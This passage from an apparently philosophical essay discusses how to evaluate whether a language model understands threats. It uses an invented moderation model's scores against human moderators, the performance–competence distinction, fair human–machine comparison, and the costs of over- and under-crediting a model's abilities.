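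The model does badly by the standard of inferential mastery. It scored 74% on the inference questions, which is far below the moderators' 93% given that guessing would score 50%. The result would look worse if 40 of the model's 52 errors were claims that a threat stops being a threat once the victim pays. The model also fails the wide version of the low standard, because that version includes most of these inferences.

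The evaluator can't yet say whether the model meets the intermediate standards. The sorting scores show that the model isn't just relying on violent words, but they don't show whether one mechanism handles all the threats. The 24 disguised threats it missed could suggest where to search. If 19 of them were phrased as compliments, the model may process compliments separately, and the evaluator could test this by examining its internal activity.

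The strict standard of articulation includes the inferences, so the model fails it whatever rule it states. Its last score, 71%, is also low. If the model said that it removes posts in which the writer says he will harm someone, people applying this rule literally would leave up many veiled threats that the model removed, so the model sorts posts better than its stated rule would. The moderators' explanations fit their decisions only slightly better, at 76%, and anyone who says that 71% is too low to count as understanding will find it hard to accept 76% as enough.

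The altered definition tests whether the model follows the policy. With 100 cases, a score of 61% is compatible with a true rate from about 51% to 71%. The new definition clearly affected the verdicts, since a model that ignored it would have scored zero, but the model did not apply it reliably. The evaluator therefore can't tell the company that the model will follow whatever definition the company writes. The model may still be following the ordinary rule against threats.

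A single accuracy figure would hide most of this. If 98% of the site's posts were like the familiar ones and 1% like each of the next two groups, the model would judge almost 99% of posts correctly. An evaluator who saw only that figure could not tell that the model often gets the consequences of a threat wrong.

### Performance and competence

The low score for inferences might have another cause. Cognitive scientists distinguish *performance*, what someone does on a particular occasion, from *competence*, the underlying knowledge or ability. A fluent English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the right word and has made a slip. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers have neglected this distinction when comparing machines with people.

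He bases his approach on research on infants. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when psychologists showed them objects that seemed to float, they stared longer at these than at objects resting on a surface, apparently because they were surprised. They knew that unsupported things fall, but their poor hand control had hidden this knowledge. Other comparisons have confirmed a difference in ability. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar.

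Firestone recommends three ways of making such comparisons fair:

- *Limit the machine as people are limited.* Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make an image-recognition network call a cat a dog. When researchers put a simulated retina in front of several networks, the changes needed to fool them were large enough to fool people too, if they saw the picture only briefly.
- *Limit people as the machine is limited.* Some networks confidently labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but they had to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from a list as well agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
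- *Adapt the task to each.* An experiment on rewards may offer adults money and children stickers, because the same reward would not motivate both.

A machine can still fail a fair test. Nine image-recognition networks learned to tell whether two shapes were touching, but did little or no better than guessing when asked whether two shapes were the same. Firestone considers whether the picture quality, the available answers or the task could explain the failure, and concludes that the difference is probably real. Those networks are much older than today's language models, but the reasoning applies to any system.

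Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define a model's competence as its computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They describe two mistakes that lead people to give models too little credit. The first, *auxiliary oversight*, is to assume that a failure always shows a lack of the ability, when something else may have caused it. For example, researchers can ask a model whether "every child has studied" is better English than "every child have studied", or they can check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Comparing probabilities often gives better results, because asking also requires the model to make an explicit judgement about grammar.

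The second mistake, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is to deny a model an ability because it doesn't work the way people do. Millière and Rathkopf agree that a lookup table of sums isn't competence at addition, but argue that a general method would count even if no human had ever used it. So the intermediate standards can require one mechanism for all threats, but they can't require it to be the one people use.

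In the invented example, the model had to answer the inference questions with a single word. The evaluator could let it reason in writing first. If its score rose from 74% to 91%, most of its original errors would have come from having to answer without written reasoning, and she could credit it with most of the inferences. She would still have to warn the company if the company's software allows only one-word answers, because the site would get the behaviour that scored 74%.

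An evaluator risks explaining away every failure, because anyone can say that a model would have succeeded under ideal conditions, much as defenders of dispositions say that Smith would carry correctly under normal ones. Millière and Rathkopf require any obstacle blamed for a failure to be separate from the ability and to actually make performance worse. The evaluator can check whether it makes performance worse by removing it. For example, if giving the model more room to write doesn't raise its score, she should stop blaming the lack of room.

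### Giving people the same test

Without the moderators' scores, the evaluator might have failed the model for missing 12% of the disguised threats, although experienced people miss 15%. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses this kind of bias, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner named "anthropofabulation". It means judging animals or machines against an inflated idea of what people can do, for example by requiring a near-perfect score from a model while dismissing people's errors as slips. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* adds that researchers have questioned machines' scores but rarely the human scores beside them.

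A fair comparison between people and models requires similar preparation as well as the same questions. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

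The evaluator therefore has to give the model and the moderators the same definitions and examples, and a comparable opportunity to work through the posts. She also needs a fair answer key. If the moderators' majority opinion decides which posts are threats, the key will contain their mistakes and so favour them. It would be better to write the disguised posts for the test, so that the writer's intention is known in advance, and to have a separate group check them. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) sets out how to test the human participants in such comparisons.

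Even then, the same score may not support the same conclusion about a person and a model. The talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) recommends borrowing tests from research on animals, infants and patients with brain injuries, but says that models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. In people, the abilities to sort threats and to reason about them go together, but in the invented results the model had only one of them. The evaluator should give both people and the model every part of the test. She should not assume that a model that passes some parts will pass the rest, even if people usually do.

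### The costs of crediting too much and too little

A company may not need all six scores. If the model only decides which posts Priya should read first, how well it sorts them may be all that matters. If it closes accounts, advises victims and writes to the police, the company also needs it to reason about what follows from a threat. It can also matter whether a model's concepts resemble ours. Beger and colleagues accept that reasoning unlike a human may help a model find new patterns in proteins, but they think it needs human abstractions if people are to understand its explanations. A policy on threats exists to protect people, so a model that applies it should treat roughly the same things as threats as people do.

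Crediting a model with too much does harm mainly in cases nobody has tested. Suppose the evaluator writes that the model "understands threats" because it sorts them well. The company reasonably infers that the model can also advise victims, and the model tells Maria that she has nothing more to fear because she has paid. Or suppose a law changes and a company pastes the new text into its model's prompt. If the model reaches its verdicts without using that text, it may keep applying the old law, and a test made up of old cases won't reveal the problem.

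Crediting a model with too little also does harm. Priya and her colleagues may spend their days reading vile posts that the model could have removed, while new threats stay up for hours. The error is worse if the ability is dangerous. If an evaluator concludes from one clumsy prompt that a model couldn't help a blackmailer, its developer may release it without safeguards.

We can make the comparison more exact. Let *p* be the probability that the model can handle a new kind of case. Let *L* be the loss if the company trusts a model that can't handle it, and *M* the loss if it refuses to trust a model that can. Trusting the model has the lower expected loss when

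(1 − *p*)*L* < *pM*, that is, when *p* > *L*/(*L* + *M*).

If the two losses are equal, as they might be when the model only puts posts in order for Priya, the company should trust it when *p* is above 50%. If wrongly trusting the model would be 19 times as bad as wrongly distrusting it, as it might be when the model writes to the police, *p* must be above 95%. When the evaluator is looking for a dangerous ability, missing it is usually the greater loss, so she should take even a modest probability seriously.

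### Whether purpose can change what understanding is

A company can use the calculation to decide when to rely on a model. The company's purpose can determine how much evidence to demand, but arguably not what understanding is. This is an objection to the view that the standard for understanding itself depends on the purpose, so that a model can understand threats well enough for one job and not for another. Suppose two companies use the same model. One needs it only to put posts in order and reports that it understands threats, while the other wants it to advise victims and reports that it doesn't. Their reports conflict even though nothing about the model differs. Similarly, Priya doesn't lose the concept of a threat when she moves to a site where mistakes can kill people, though her new employer would be right to test her more carefully.

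A defender of varying standards can reply that "understands" works like "tall". The same woman can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player, so both companies' reports could be true. This fits some of what people say. We readily say that an eight-year-old understands addition, and a mathematician who denies it may only be applying a higher standard.

The standards for having a concept differ in which abilities they require, not just in how high they set the threshold. An evaluator who stops asking about inferences has dropped part of the test, while accepting 74% on the inference questions only lowers the pass mark. Brandom's reason for denying the parrot the concept of red doesn't depend on how much is at stake.

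The objection therefore seems right about the difference between sorting and inferring, even if the standard for "understands" can vary in other respects. The evaluator can accept it and still tell the first company that the model sorts threats as well as experienced moderators do, which is all the company needed to know.
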